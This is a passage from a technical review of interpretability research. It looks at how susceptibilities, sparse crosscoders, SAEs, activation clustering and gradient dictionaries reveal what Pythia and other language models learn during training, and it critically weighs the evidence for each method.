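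Susceptibilities hardly correlated with the effect of switching a head off, at least for the two heads and two kinds of text that the team plotted. The team concludes that susceptibilities provide different information. But switching heads off is a standard way to test what heads do, so the result also leaves claims about the expression and suppression of individual tokens without independent support.

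### An unexpected structure for spaces

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) tracked the same model's response matrix through training. They treated each token's 16 susceptibilities as coordinates and plotted the tokens with UMAP, which reduces many dimensions to two or three while trying to keep near neighbours together. At step 900, different kinds of token were mostly mixed together. Repeated sequences later moved away from the other tokens as the induction heads formed. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second component's share of the variation among these tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.

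No known mechanism explained the other large change. By step 9,000, a group of spaces and line breaks had separated from the main cloud. It later rejoined the cloud as a projection that the team call the spacing fin. Tokens in the fin follow other spaces or line breaks, and those nearer its outer edge tend to follow more of them, sometimes hundreds. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has developed a way, perhaps spread across many heads, to tell spaces apart and count them.

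The spacing fin is a better example of discovery than the induction result because nobody was looking for it. Human categories still helped, since the team coloured the points by eight predefined kinds of token, including spacing, which made the fin stand out as a block of one colour. The fin may also be prominent partly because the tokeniser often makes each space a separate token.

The idea that the model counts is still only a guess. As a run of spaces gets longer, the model might become more confident that another space will follow, and this could put the tokens in the same order without any counting.

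In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tested whether the fin depends on the training data. When they retrained the model on text with every run of spaces shortened to a single space, the fin lost its orderly arrangement. When they instead replaced about half of the closing curly brackets with runs of 1 to 50 brackets, a similar fin made of brackets appeared. The fin may therefore be a general response to long runs of similar tokens, not just spaces.

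### Why similar predictions should give similar responses

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker et al., 2026) offers a theory of why tokens should form clusters. The theory uses a table with a column for every context and a row for every possible next token, where each cell contains the probability of that token in that context. Singular value decomposition splits the table into modes, ordered by strength. Each mode pairs a pattern across contexts with a pattern across next tokens.

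Their toy example has three equally common contexts that end in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first and a line break always follows the second. After the third, suppose that each is equally likely. The strongest mode, with strength 0.71, treats all three contexts alike. The other, with strength 0.58, contrasts capitals with line breaks. A continuation's propensity for a mode measures how far that mode accounts for it:

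| Context | Next token | Propensity for mode 1 | Propensity for mode 2 | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Capital | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1 |
| First | Line break | 0.71 | −0.87 | 0 |
| Second | Line break | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Third | Either | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |

The probability is the sum of the propensities, each multiplied by its mode's strength. For a capital after the first context, this is 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.58 × 0.87, which is 1 apart from rounding. The third context doesn't contribute to the second mode because it doesn't favour either continuation.

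Susceptibilities divide up in a similar way. For token y after context x,

χ(x, y) = Σ s_αβ(x, y) χ_αβ − χ̄,

where s_αβ is the propensity for context pattern α combined with token pattern β, χ_αβ is the model's response to that combination, and χ̄ is the same for every token. (Combinations with α different from β distinguish the first and third rows of the table.) The propensities depend only on the data and the responses χ_αβ only on the pattern and the model. Two continuations with similar propensities should therefore have similar susceptibilities. This gives a precise meaning to the idea that two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons. If two examples differ only in a mode that the model hasn't learned, their susceptibilities will be similar as well.

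The argument works only if weak modes don't matter much. With every mode included, the definitions make the propensity lists of any two different examples perpendicular, so no two examples are close. Two examples can still be close in the strongest modes, and the model's responses to them will then be similar if it responds little to the weaker ones. Researchers can't check this for real text, because computing its modes would require the true probability of every token after every context. The theory gives a possible reason why clusters form, but finding a cluster doesn't confirm that it corresponds to a mode.

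### Clustering 780,000 examples

Gordon's team took 60,000 tokens, each with its context, from each of 13 sources in the Pile. For each token, they estimated the susceptibilities of 32 components of the fully trained Pythia-14M, most of them attention heads. They then clustered the 780,000 lists of 32 numbers:

1. Rescale each component's values to have a mean of zero and the same spread. Then subtract each token's own average across components, which removes the shared response that would otherwise dominate.
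2. Link each token to its 45 nearest neighbours. Give a link of length d the weight exp(−d²/(σ₁σ₂)), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the distances from the two tokens to their own 45th neighbours.
3. Pick a random token that the search hasn't yet dealt with. Rank the tokens around it by how often a random walk along the links visits them, if the walk has a 0.1% chance of jumping back to the start at each step. The team's approximation reaches about 10,000 tokens.
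4. Find the point in the ranking where the tokens above it form the set with the lowest conductance.
5. If that set contains more than 99% of the tokens reached, treat it as part of the undifferentiated main body and set aside everything reached. If it contains fewer than 20 tokens, set aside only the starting token. Otherwise, save it as a cluster.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until fewer than 0.1% of the tokens remain.

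Conductance measures how poorly a set is separated from its surroundings. It is the total weight of links leaving the set divided by the total weight of link ends inside it. A set with 40 internal links and 20 outgoing ones, all of weight 1, has 2 × 40 + 20 = 100 link ends and a conductance of 0.2. A random 1% of the tokens would have a conductance of about 0.99, since nearly all their links would lead outside the set.

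The algorithm doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. Its results depend on the number of neighbours and, according to the team, on a conductance threshold, although they found that reasonable changes made little difference. The published procedure doesn't include such a threshold, so anyone repeating the work would need to check whether the code uses one.

The accuracy of the susceptibilities is also uncertain. Gordon's team used a variant of SGLD, and Ji and colleagues found that SGLD moved far from the trained weights of Pythia-1B. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites a proof by Elliott and Murfet that the estimates approach the true values as nβ grows without limit and β shrinks to zero. Gordon's team set nβ to only 3 for Pythia-14M, so the proof is little assurance that their estimates are accurate.

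### What the 510 clusters contain

The algorithm found 510 clusters. Some separate different uses of the same token:

| Token | Use in one cluster | Use in another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| * | Multiplication sign | Marker for italics |
| ( | Opening a function's input, as in f(x) | Opening a multiple-choice option, as in (a) |
| / | Fraction bar | Separator in a date |
| 00 | Minutes in a time | Part of a hexadecimal number |
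| $ | Start of a formula | End of a formula |

Other clusters group different tokens. One contains the variable names h, u, y, o and w after a multiplication sign, another contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, and a third contains the exponents 4 to 7. Opening and closing quotation marks are in separate clusters, and one cluster of closing marks includes several tokens that combine the mark with other punctuation.

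So the clusters don't simply sort tokens by identity, but most contain little variety. Their average entropy is 1.23, about the variety of two or three equally common tokens. Many contain a fixed phrase, such as "States" after "United". Like the gradient and POLCA clusters, they haven't been compared with simple groupings by token. The preceding token and the type of document are often enough to distinguish the uses in the table.

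The 510 clusters don't each represent a distinct skill. Two contain "States" after "United", and at least four contain the conjunction "and" in similar positions. Some skills may also involve several clusters. In HTML, the code behind web pages, different clusters contain a tag's opening bracket, its name, its attributes and the closing tag. Gordon and colleagues think such linked clusters reflect linked patterns in the data. They identified these links by reading the clusters and didn't test whether the model uses one step to predict the next.

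A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, named the clusters, and people then reviewed the names. For 12 clusters, the team also checked whether 30 randomly chosen examples fitted a common theme. More than 90% fitted in seven clusters, including all those the team had picked at random, and only one cluster fell below 75%. Examples that didn't fit were often related, such as years in a cluster of months and seasons. These are good results for a small sample, but the team don't describe the check as blind, and someone who already knows a cluster's name may be generous in judging what fits.

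Each token belongs to at most one cluster, although the theory describes every token as a mixture of modes. QDG had the same problem with predictions that depend on several quanta. Gordon and colleagues suggest that training a sparse dictionary on the susceptibilities could help, since it could describe a token as a combination of several patterns.

### Comparisons with features, noise and larger models

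The team compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, a common kind of sparse dictionary. No trained autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so they used ones from three layers of Pythia-70M. They counted a feature as matching a cluster if, in at least 80% of the examples checked, its activation on the predicted token was at least 0.1 and in the top tenth of its activations on that token and the text around it.

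By this test, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a matching feature. Most of the matching features were active on fewer than 5% of examples from other clusters, so the matches weren't just features that are active everywhere.

Some matches are still hard to interpret. In the published list, one feature matches three different clusters: the variable name v in maths problems, a LaTeX typesetting command, and slashes in Enron email addresses. A feature that detects a particular token would also match any cluster made up of that token, however the cluster was formed. Gordon's team don't report how many matches they would get by grouping examples by their next token. The unmatched clusters aren't necessarily new discoveries, because the two methods were applied to different models and a feature could narrowly miss the 80% threshold.

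To find out whether the sampling mattered, the team repeated the analysis with random noise around the trained weights, without favouring settings with low loss:

| | Usual sampling | Random noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Average size | 976 | 567 |
| Average token entropy | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| Variation explained by the first component | 71% | 87% |

With noise, opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated. Assuming the clusters don't overlap, the usual clusters cover about 64% of the tokens and the noise clusters about 21%. The loss therefore contributes useful information. But noise alone still produced hundreds of clusters, so a large number of clusters is weak evidence for the theory behind susceptibilities.

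The team tested whether Pythia-14M's clusters were also clusters in larger models. They computed susceptibilities for the same tokens in five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, built a new network of links for each model, and measured the conductance of the original clusters. It was well below 1 in every model, while random sets scored about 1. The larger models evidently respond similarly to tokens in the same cluster. But clusters made up of occurrences of a single token might have low conductance in any model, so this is not strong evidence that the models share a mechanism.

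Searching for new clusters in each model was less successful:

| Parameters | Components measured | Clusters found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 million | 32 | 510 |
| 31 million | 56 | 358 |
| 70 million | 56 | 254 |
| 160 million | 158 | 311 |
| 410 million | 410 | 241 |
| 1.4 billion | 410 | 249 |

Almost all the new clusters corresponded to recognisable patterns, but most of those patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M. The larger models are more capable, so the method must be missing much of what they have learned. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling becomes harder with more parameters, that distances become noisier with more components, and that responses to more modes may blur the clusters together. They haven't tested which of these matters most.

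Cost is a smaller obstacle. Baker's team estimated about $5,000 for one checkpoint of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, but following a model through many checkpoints would multiply that.

### Changing the data to change the model

If susceptibilities show how a change in the data affects a model's components, researchers should also be able to work backwards from a desired effect to the data that would produce it. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. For small changes,

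change in components = χ × change in data,

where χ is now the whole response matrix, arranged with a row for each component. The pseudoinverse of χ then gives the smallest change in the data that comes closest to the desired effect. To strengthen or weaken the induction heads, they could simply re-weight tokens according to the second principal component.

The team scored the 3-million-parameter model's training tokens along this component. They gave tokens with scores below −2, which were strong examples of induction, a new weight in the loss, and kept a weight of 1 for tokens with scores above 0. Tokens in between got intermediate weights, so if the new weight was 4, a token with a score of −1 would count 2.5 times. They then trained four models from scratch for each of four new weights.

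With a weight of 0, almost no induction heads formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and scored higher on the standard test for induction. Models with the ordinary weight of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Removing the induction tokens also changed responses to some other kinds of token, such as numbers and word endings, so the intervention wasn't perfectly targeted.

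This is much stronger evidence than a match between clusters and familiar categories. It shows that the second component identifies examples that teach the model induction. But the scores came from a model that had already learned induction, and Wang and Murfet don't compare them with a simple rule that looks for repeated pairs of tokens, which might have worked just as well.

The other experiment used small transformers that classify strings of brackets as properly nested or not. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network could get every training example right by checking the nesting or by only comparing the two counts. Its accuracy on the missing strings shows which rule it learned.

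Since Bayesian inference favours the lower LLC when losses are equal, the team looked for training strings that would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other. They found two recognisable types, generated more of each, and trained 100 networks on each dataset:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the missing strings |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more strings that are nearly nested | 0.004 |
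| With more strings that have nearly equal counts | 0.497 |

Both changes moved the networks in the predicted direction. With more nearly nested strings, all 100 networks learned to compare the counts. The explanation held up only partly. The strings with nearly equal counts should have raised the LLC of the networks that compare counts, but they lowered the LLC of both kinds of network, especially those that check nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a theory of small changes.

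In both experiments, the researchers already knew which mechanism or rule they wanted to influence. Neither experiment involved the 510 clusters from Pythia-14M, so nobody has yet shown that any of them corresponds to something the model learns as a unit. Researchers could test this with a similar intervention, giving the examples in one cluster zero weight, retraining the model, and checking whether it gets worse at new examples of that kind while its other predictions stay about the same.

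## Following learned features from checkpoint to checkpoint

Researchers can also group examples by the features they activate in a sparse dictionary. An example can belong to many groups at once, which suits predictions that depend on several skills. Researchers can train dictionaries on saved checkpoints to try to find when the model learned each feature.

### Sparse autoencoders

The usual kind of dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few features at a time. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder adds up the features' directions in proportion:

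x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b.

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version of the activations x, fᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its direction and b is a constant. There are usually many more features than dimensions in x. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using features. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two together can rebuild x with activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. The third can rebuild it alone with an activation of 5, for a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the single direction that fits. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k most active features.

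Training an SAE doesn't require labels, but a person or language model still has to name the features, usually by reading the examples that activate each one most strongly.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

SAEs trained on different checkpoints number their features differently and may divide up the activations differently, so it is hard to tell which feature at step 1,000 corresponds to which at step 10,000. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, avoided the problem with a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. For each token x, it computes a single set of feature activations from every checkpoint's activations aₜ(x), then rebuilds each checkpoint separately:

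f(x) = σ(Σₜ Eₜaₜ(x) + b)

âₜ(x) = Dₜf(x) + cₜ.

Eₜ and Dₜ are the encoder and decoder for checkpoint t. The terms b and cₜ are constants, and σ sets weak activations to zero. The training objective sums the reconstruction errors and penalties over all checkpoints.

Each column of Dₜ is a feature's direction at checkpoint t, and the column's length across checkpoints shows when the feature is present. Suppose a feature for plural nouns has an activation of 2 on "teachers", but the model at step 128 doesn't yet represent plurals. If the feature's decoder column had length 0.5 at that checkpoint, it would add an unwanted vector of length 1 to the reconstruction and also incur a penalty. Training therefore shrinks the column towards zero at step 128 and lets it grow at later checkpoints.

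Ge's team checked this interpretation by training probes on one checkpoint's activations to detect whether each feature was active. The probes made smaller errors where the decoder was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87. So decoder length is a reasonable measure of whether a checkpoint contains the information, though it doesn't show that the model uses that information.

### Most features start near step 1,000

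Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on one middle layer each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 800 million tokens of text and 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. The dictionaries had up to 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger one.

Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the untrained network, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. The others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and peaked at various later times. Most of these lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come at or after step 1,000, so a feature that forms then must last almost to the end of training to pass 60%.

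Some features appeared abruptly and others gradually, so the results only partly support the idea that smooth learning consists of many sudden steps. The study's later checkpoints are too far apart to show how abruptly late features formed.

More complex features tended to peak later. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 100 randomly chosen features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The scores correlated with peak time at 0.31, so timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in complexity. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) found a stronger correlation, close to 0.5, between the complexity of an image model's features and how late in training they became decodable. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) likewise reports that features for particular tokens exist from the start, while features for concepts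 form gradually.

Ge's team also used simple rules to find familiar types of feature in Pythia-6.9B. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits how induction heads work, but those heads form in Pythia by about step 5,000, so many induction features appeared well after the heads did.

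The dictionary may explain part of the delay. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found three features that all responded to long stretches of repeated text, each during a different period of training. They searched for features with similar directions and found three in a dictionary of 6,144 features and eight in one of 98,304, with almost exactly one in use at each checkpoint after step 2,000. A large dictionary can split a lasting ability into a series of short-lived features, so a new feature may only be a slightly changed version of an old one. Ge's team consider such splitting rare and found it mainly among frequently active features.

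### Two proposed phases

The loss falls fastest before most features have formed. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model first learns simple statistics, such as how often single tokens and pairs of adjacent tokens occur. During this period, its predictions quickly came to match these frequencies, and its loss approached the lowest value possible with them alone. The researchers call this the statistical learning phase, and the period after it the feature learning phase.

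They also measured how much room each feature has to itself:

dimensionality of feature i = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(d̂ᵢ·dⱼ)²,

where d̂ᵢ is dᵢ scaled to length one. Two features of equal length score 1 each if they are perpendicular and ½ each if they point the same way. The total over all features fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. Ge's team take this to mean that the original features are squeezed together to make room for new ones.

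The evidence for the second phase is more direct than for the first. Sparse dictionaries are poorly suited to finding anything that a model represents with many dimensions at once. Ge and colleagues believe the model represents things this way early in training, so it could be learning more than token frequencies before step 1,000 without producing many new features.

### Linking features to performance

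To find out which features matter for a task, Ge's team estimated each one's effect on the model's answer:

attribution of feature i = fᵢ × ∂m/∂fᵢ,

where m is a score such as the model's preference for "are" over "is". They averaged the slope over ten points between a baseline and the feature's actual activation, since it may change along the way. They then removed the highest-ranked features, or kept only those, and measured the score again.

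The experiments used 1,000 examples each of subject–verb agreement, induction, and a task that requires working out which of two people receives an object. For sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk". Each of three features contributed most to the score at different points in training.

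Removing a few dozen features disrupted performance on every task. Keeping only the top features restored performance on agreement and induction but not on the third task, which probably needs many features that the attribution scores did not pick out. These tests link specific features to the model's abilities, but they are top-down because the researchers chose the tasks and supplied the right and wrong answers.

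### Features keep changing after accuracy levels off

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time from three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. They chose checkpoints where accuracy on grammar tests or the model's activations changed markedly. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens (roughly steps 60 to 2,000), and changed little afterwards.

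For each feature, they estimated the effect on the model's answers at each checkpoint and divided its size by the total over the checkpoints. A score of 1 means the feature mattered at only one of them. Some of the Pythia-1B features were:

| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
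| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for grammatical categories replaced features for particular tokens, even while accuracy stayed the same. In BLOOM, some features worked in only one language early in training, and later features covered several. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the features Hindi did share were for punctuation.

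The way a model produces its answers can therefore keep changing after its benchmark score has stopped rising. The model might still be learning, or it might be replacing one adequate method with another. Bayazit and colleagues named the features by hand and acknowledge that this is subjective. They also found features from very early checkpoints harder to interpret, which may make the shift from tokens to grammar look more clear-cut than it is.

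### Why studies date features differently

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, reached a very different date for when concepts emerge. They trained a single SAE on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B, using exam questions from many subjects, and applied it to 24 earlier checkpoints. Fewer than 3% of its concepts were active in the first 1,000 steps. The share of active concepts fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps.

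Their features concern academic subjects, such as economic growth or Newton's laws, which a model might well learn later than grammar. But the method also assumes that a concept keeps the same direction throughout training. In Ge's crosscoders, most features turned so sharply around step 1,000 that their earlier and later directions were nearly perpendicular, and they kept rotating slowly afterwards. An SAE trained on the final model could easily miss a concept that an earlier checkpoint represents in another direction. The sudden dip at 30,000 steps also fits a change in directions better than a brief loss of knowledge.

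Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained a separate SAE for each of four layers at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They matched features between neighbouring checkpoints if their activations on the same 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. A feature can therefore be matched even if its direction changes, as long as it responds to the same text.

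About 50 features in each model lasted for at least four of the six checkpoints after the start of training, and most of them (73% in the smaller model and 59% in the larger) were present by step 1,000. Their directions took much longer to settle. When the team replaced these features' final directions in Pythia-160M with those from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the features. This supports the view that Sawmya's late date partly reflects when the directions settled rather than when the model gained the knowledge.

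Stecher's team also compared the effect of removing the lasting features with that of removing two other groups of about the same size. They arranged features in a hierarchy, in which a broad feature sits above narrower ones that are active on some of the same tokens. The table gives the rise in loss:

| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lasting features | 0.90 | 0.52 |
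| Shorter-lived features at the same level | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Features at the bottom level | −0.01 | 0.24 |

The lasting features matter most in both models, though the uncertainty ranges of the first two rows overlap in the smaller one. Most of the damage came from features that track the boundaries between bytes of text, rather than features with more recognisable meanings. So the features a model depends on most may be of little interest to someone looking for capabilities.

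The paper's best-known figure needs more caution. Stecher and colleagues report that features appear, disappear and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. But their first two checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, while most of the later ones are 30,000 or 40,000 apart, so the rate per step would be 30 to 40 times higher in the first interval than in most later ones even if every comparison found the same number of unmatched features. Some mismatches are also bound to occur because separately trained SAEs learn partly different features, even from the same model.

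### Dictionaries for the output weights

A model can contain the right information without yet being able to express it. For each token in its vocabulary, it has a list of output weights, w. It computes the token's score from its final activations h as h·w, and the scores determine the probabilities. Between two checkpoints, a token's score therefore changes by

Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw,

where Δ marks the change in each quantity. A prediction can improve because the activations changed, because the output weights changed, or both.

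In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a crosscoder directly to the output weights. Each training example is a token's list of weights at 32 checkpoints, so the method needs neither text nor labels. A feature is a direction in which the weights of a group of tokens move together. The team applied the method to Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and to OLMo-2-7B. The crosscoders explained between 81% and 92% of the variation in the weights.

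They combined six measures of change, such as how far the features rotate, and looked for the period in which several were high at once. To see how often this would happen by chance, they shifted each measure in time independently of the others:

| Model | Period of greatest change (steps) | Share of training completed | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M | 512–1,600 | 0.4–1.1% | 0.005 |
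| Pythia-1B | 512–1,600 | 0.4–1.1% | 0.005 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 512–1,600 | 0.4–1.1% | 0.04 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9,000–28,000 | 1–3% | 0.12 |

The period in Pythia is also when most of Ge's features begin to form. At the largest sizes, the evidence is only moderate for Pythia-6.9B, and the peak in OLMo-2-7B could be due to chance. Nearly all the features in Pythia-6.9B persist through training, while most of those in OLMo-2-7B emerge late.

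The choice of checkpoints can greatly change such patterns. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed. When the team left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%.

To find out what the output weights had learned, He and colleagues tested them against 35 word categories from the lexical database WordNet, such as nouns for animals. In Pythia-160M, probes could detect all 35 by step 1,000. The researchers introduced these human categories only after using the dictionary to locate the period of change, and the probes did not depend on the dictionary.

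### Knowing before saying

The team then compared the activations with the model's answers on subject–verb agreement. By step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, a probe could classify the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly, even for nouns absent from its training data, but the model's choice between verbs such as "is" and "are" was still at chance.

Swapping the output weights gives a more direct comparison. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When the output weights from the end of training are applied to the same activations, "are" becomes more likely. Across simple agreement sentences, the swap raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. But much of this gain depends on how the final weights are oriented, since accuracy was only 57% after the team rotated them to align as closely as possible with the earlier ones.

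He and colleagues also trained models with 31 million parameters, using different learning rates for the output weights. Multiplying that rate by four moved the typical feature's peak from step 64 to step 32, and dividing it by four moved the peak to step 128. The models' answers caught up with their activations sooner when the rate was higher. The final losses differed by no more than 0.06.

This matters for any method that uses loss to date when a model learns a skill, including POLCA and the clustering of loss curves. Very early in training, a group of examples may improve together because the output weights have caught up, after the rest of the model has already learned what it needs to predict them. He and colleagues point out that induction heads form soon after Pythia's output weights change most. The problem shrinks later, once each checkpoint's own output weights suit its activations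 best. The evidence on learning rates comes from one run per setting in very small models.

### Clustering the activations directly

A simpler approach is to cluster the activations directly, without a dictionary, as researchers did with small recurrent networks as early as 1990. Each token then belongs to one cluster, which researchers can describe by its average activation. An informal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used k-means to divide activations from one layer into 64 clusters, then repeatedly split each cluster in two until there were 2,048. Some of the first 64 were already recognisable, such as adjectives, place names and biomedical terms. Later splits produced separate clusters for "in" after a verb, "in" at the start of a sentence and "in" in medical text.

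A language model then had to tell 20 examples from one group apart from 20 drawn from different groups. It succeeded about 97% of the time for clusters and 79% for SAE features. This comparison favours the clusters because the examples shown were the most typical 0.01% of each of the 64 clusters, while for the SAE's 65,536 features they were about half of all available examples, including many weak ones.

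The clusters also had some effect on the model's output. After the text "import java", replacing the last activation with one pointing towards the average of a cluster for "org" made the model continue as though it had just read "org". This is encouraging, but using the activation of the word "org" itself would probably do much the same. A stricter test would use clusters that contain many different tokens.

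Clustering takes much less computation than training a large dictionary, and researchers can compare clusters across checkpoints by checking which tokens they share, however far the activations have rotated. Its main weakness is that it puts each token in only one group. A dictionary could represent a plural noun in a French legal document with separate features for number, language and subject, while a clustering algorithm groups the noun by whichever similarity it weights most heavily.

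### Do the features help with practical tasks?

If dictionary features match the concepts a model uses, they should help researchers detect those concepts or control the model's output. Tests of this have had mostly disappointing results.

*AxBench*, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, compares methods on two tasks, using the open Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The first task is steering, which means making a model write about a chosen topic or avoid it, and the second is detecting whether a passage contains the topic. Well-written prompts steered most reliably, followed closely by fine-tuning. Simple statistics of the activations were best at detection, and SAEs lagged on both tasks.

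Kantamneni et al. (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested classifiers that read a labelled property from SAE features instead of raw activations, focusing on difficult conditions where SAEs might be expected to help most. Classifiers using SAE features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. Simpler methods also gave similar results in spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, tasks for which SAEs had seemed useful. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team describe these findings as "substantially more negative" than their earlier ones.

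A commenter under that post argues that the results matter little to someone who uses SAEs only to discover unknown features, but accepts them as evidence that SAEs are less useful more widely. The distinction is fair, but it leaves discovery without an easy test, because detecting known concepts well would have been the most convenient evidence that the unknown ones are real. The commenter also objects that the tests used the same layer for every task, when some concepts may be easy to find only in another layer. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, cite the growing number of negative results as a reason to ask whether SAEs recover meaningful features at all.

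In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs because it relied on existing feature labels, which language models had written. They labelled features of Gemma 2 9B using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity predicted the tag. They then kept the 50 best matches among features that also seemed able to influence the output.

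Steering with these features came close to AxBench's reference score for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but was still below prompting. Better labels may not account for the whole improvement, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench used one for all of them. They also tested only topics for which a good feature existed, so the result doesn't show that an SAE will have a usable feature for a topic chosen in advance.

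Their SAE finds directions without labels, but the method uses labels to name them, and choosing the directions that steer well took thousands of human tags. The labels from those tags also seem to describe what the features do. When the team checked only whether steering with a feature introduced its named topic, it often did.

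## Decomposing fine-tuning gradients and clustering generated answers

Sparse dictionaries can decompose gradients as well as activations. Gradient Atoms, a method from March 2026, uses them to identify what a model learns in fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Unlike Quanta Discovery from Gradients, it can assign several directions to one training document, so a request for a bulleted list of Python functions could count as both a list and code.

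### From gradients to atoms

The method has six steps:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. Then compute one gradient for each training document, covering only these small matrices.
2. Rescale the gradients using an estimate of the loss's curvature, so that a few sharply curved directions don't dominate. In the toy loss from the first section, ½(100a² + b²), the gradient at a = 0.1 and b = 1 is 10 along a and 1 along b. Dividing each part by its curvature gives 0.1 and 1.
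3. Learn a dictionary of directions, called atoms, that can rebuild every rescaled gradient from a few atoms at a time.
4. Give each atom a coherence score, which is high if the documents that use it most have similar gradients.
5. Read the 20 documents that use an atom most strongly, and name it.
6. Undo the rescaling to turn the atom back into a change of weights, which can be added to the model or subtracted from it.

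In its standard form, the dictionary learning in step 3 balances reconstruction error against a penalty for using atoms, as sparse autoencoders do. A larger penalty weight, α, makes each document use fewer atoms.

The main experiment used 5,000 documents, 500 atoms, an α of 0.1 and Gemma-3 4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The added matrices had only 2.2 million parameters, so computing the gradients took less than three minutes on eight A100 GPUs. The remaining steps, apart from reading the documents, took about 25 minutes on ordinary processors.

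### What the atoms contain

Only five of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.5, and 43 had one above 0.1. The table shows those five and three others:

| Documents that use the atom most | Coherence | Number of documents using it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia with one-word or numeric answers | 0.73 | 139 |
| Grammar and sentence editing | 0.67 | 110 |
| Yes/no and true/false questions | 0.65 | 156 |
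| Simple arithmetic | 0.64 | 124 |
| Sorting items into several categories | 0.61 | 176 |
| Requests with missing input | 0.23 | 57 |
| Unclear requests | 0.11 | 47 |
| Bulleted lists | 0.10 | 143 |

The atoms mostly correspond to types of task rather than topics, and nobody had to supply a list of tasks. But four of the five most coherent atoms involve very short answers. The gradient for a one-word answer comes from only a few predictions, so documents whose answers are the same word or number will tend to have similar gradients. Michaud's clusters similarly tend to collect predictions of the same token. Comparing the atoms with a simple grouping of documents by the length and first word of the answer would show how much the atoms add.

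The number of atoms also doesn't equal the number of skills. Among the 50 most coherent atoms, at least five concern writing code and three concern correcting grammar. A dictionary of a different size would probably divide these tasks differently.

### Steering with an atom

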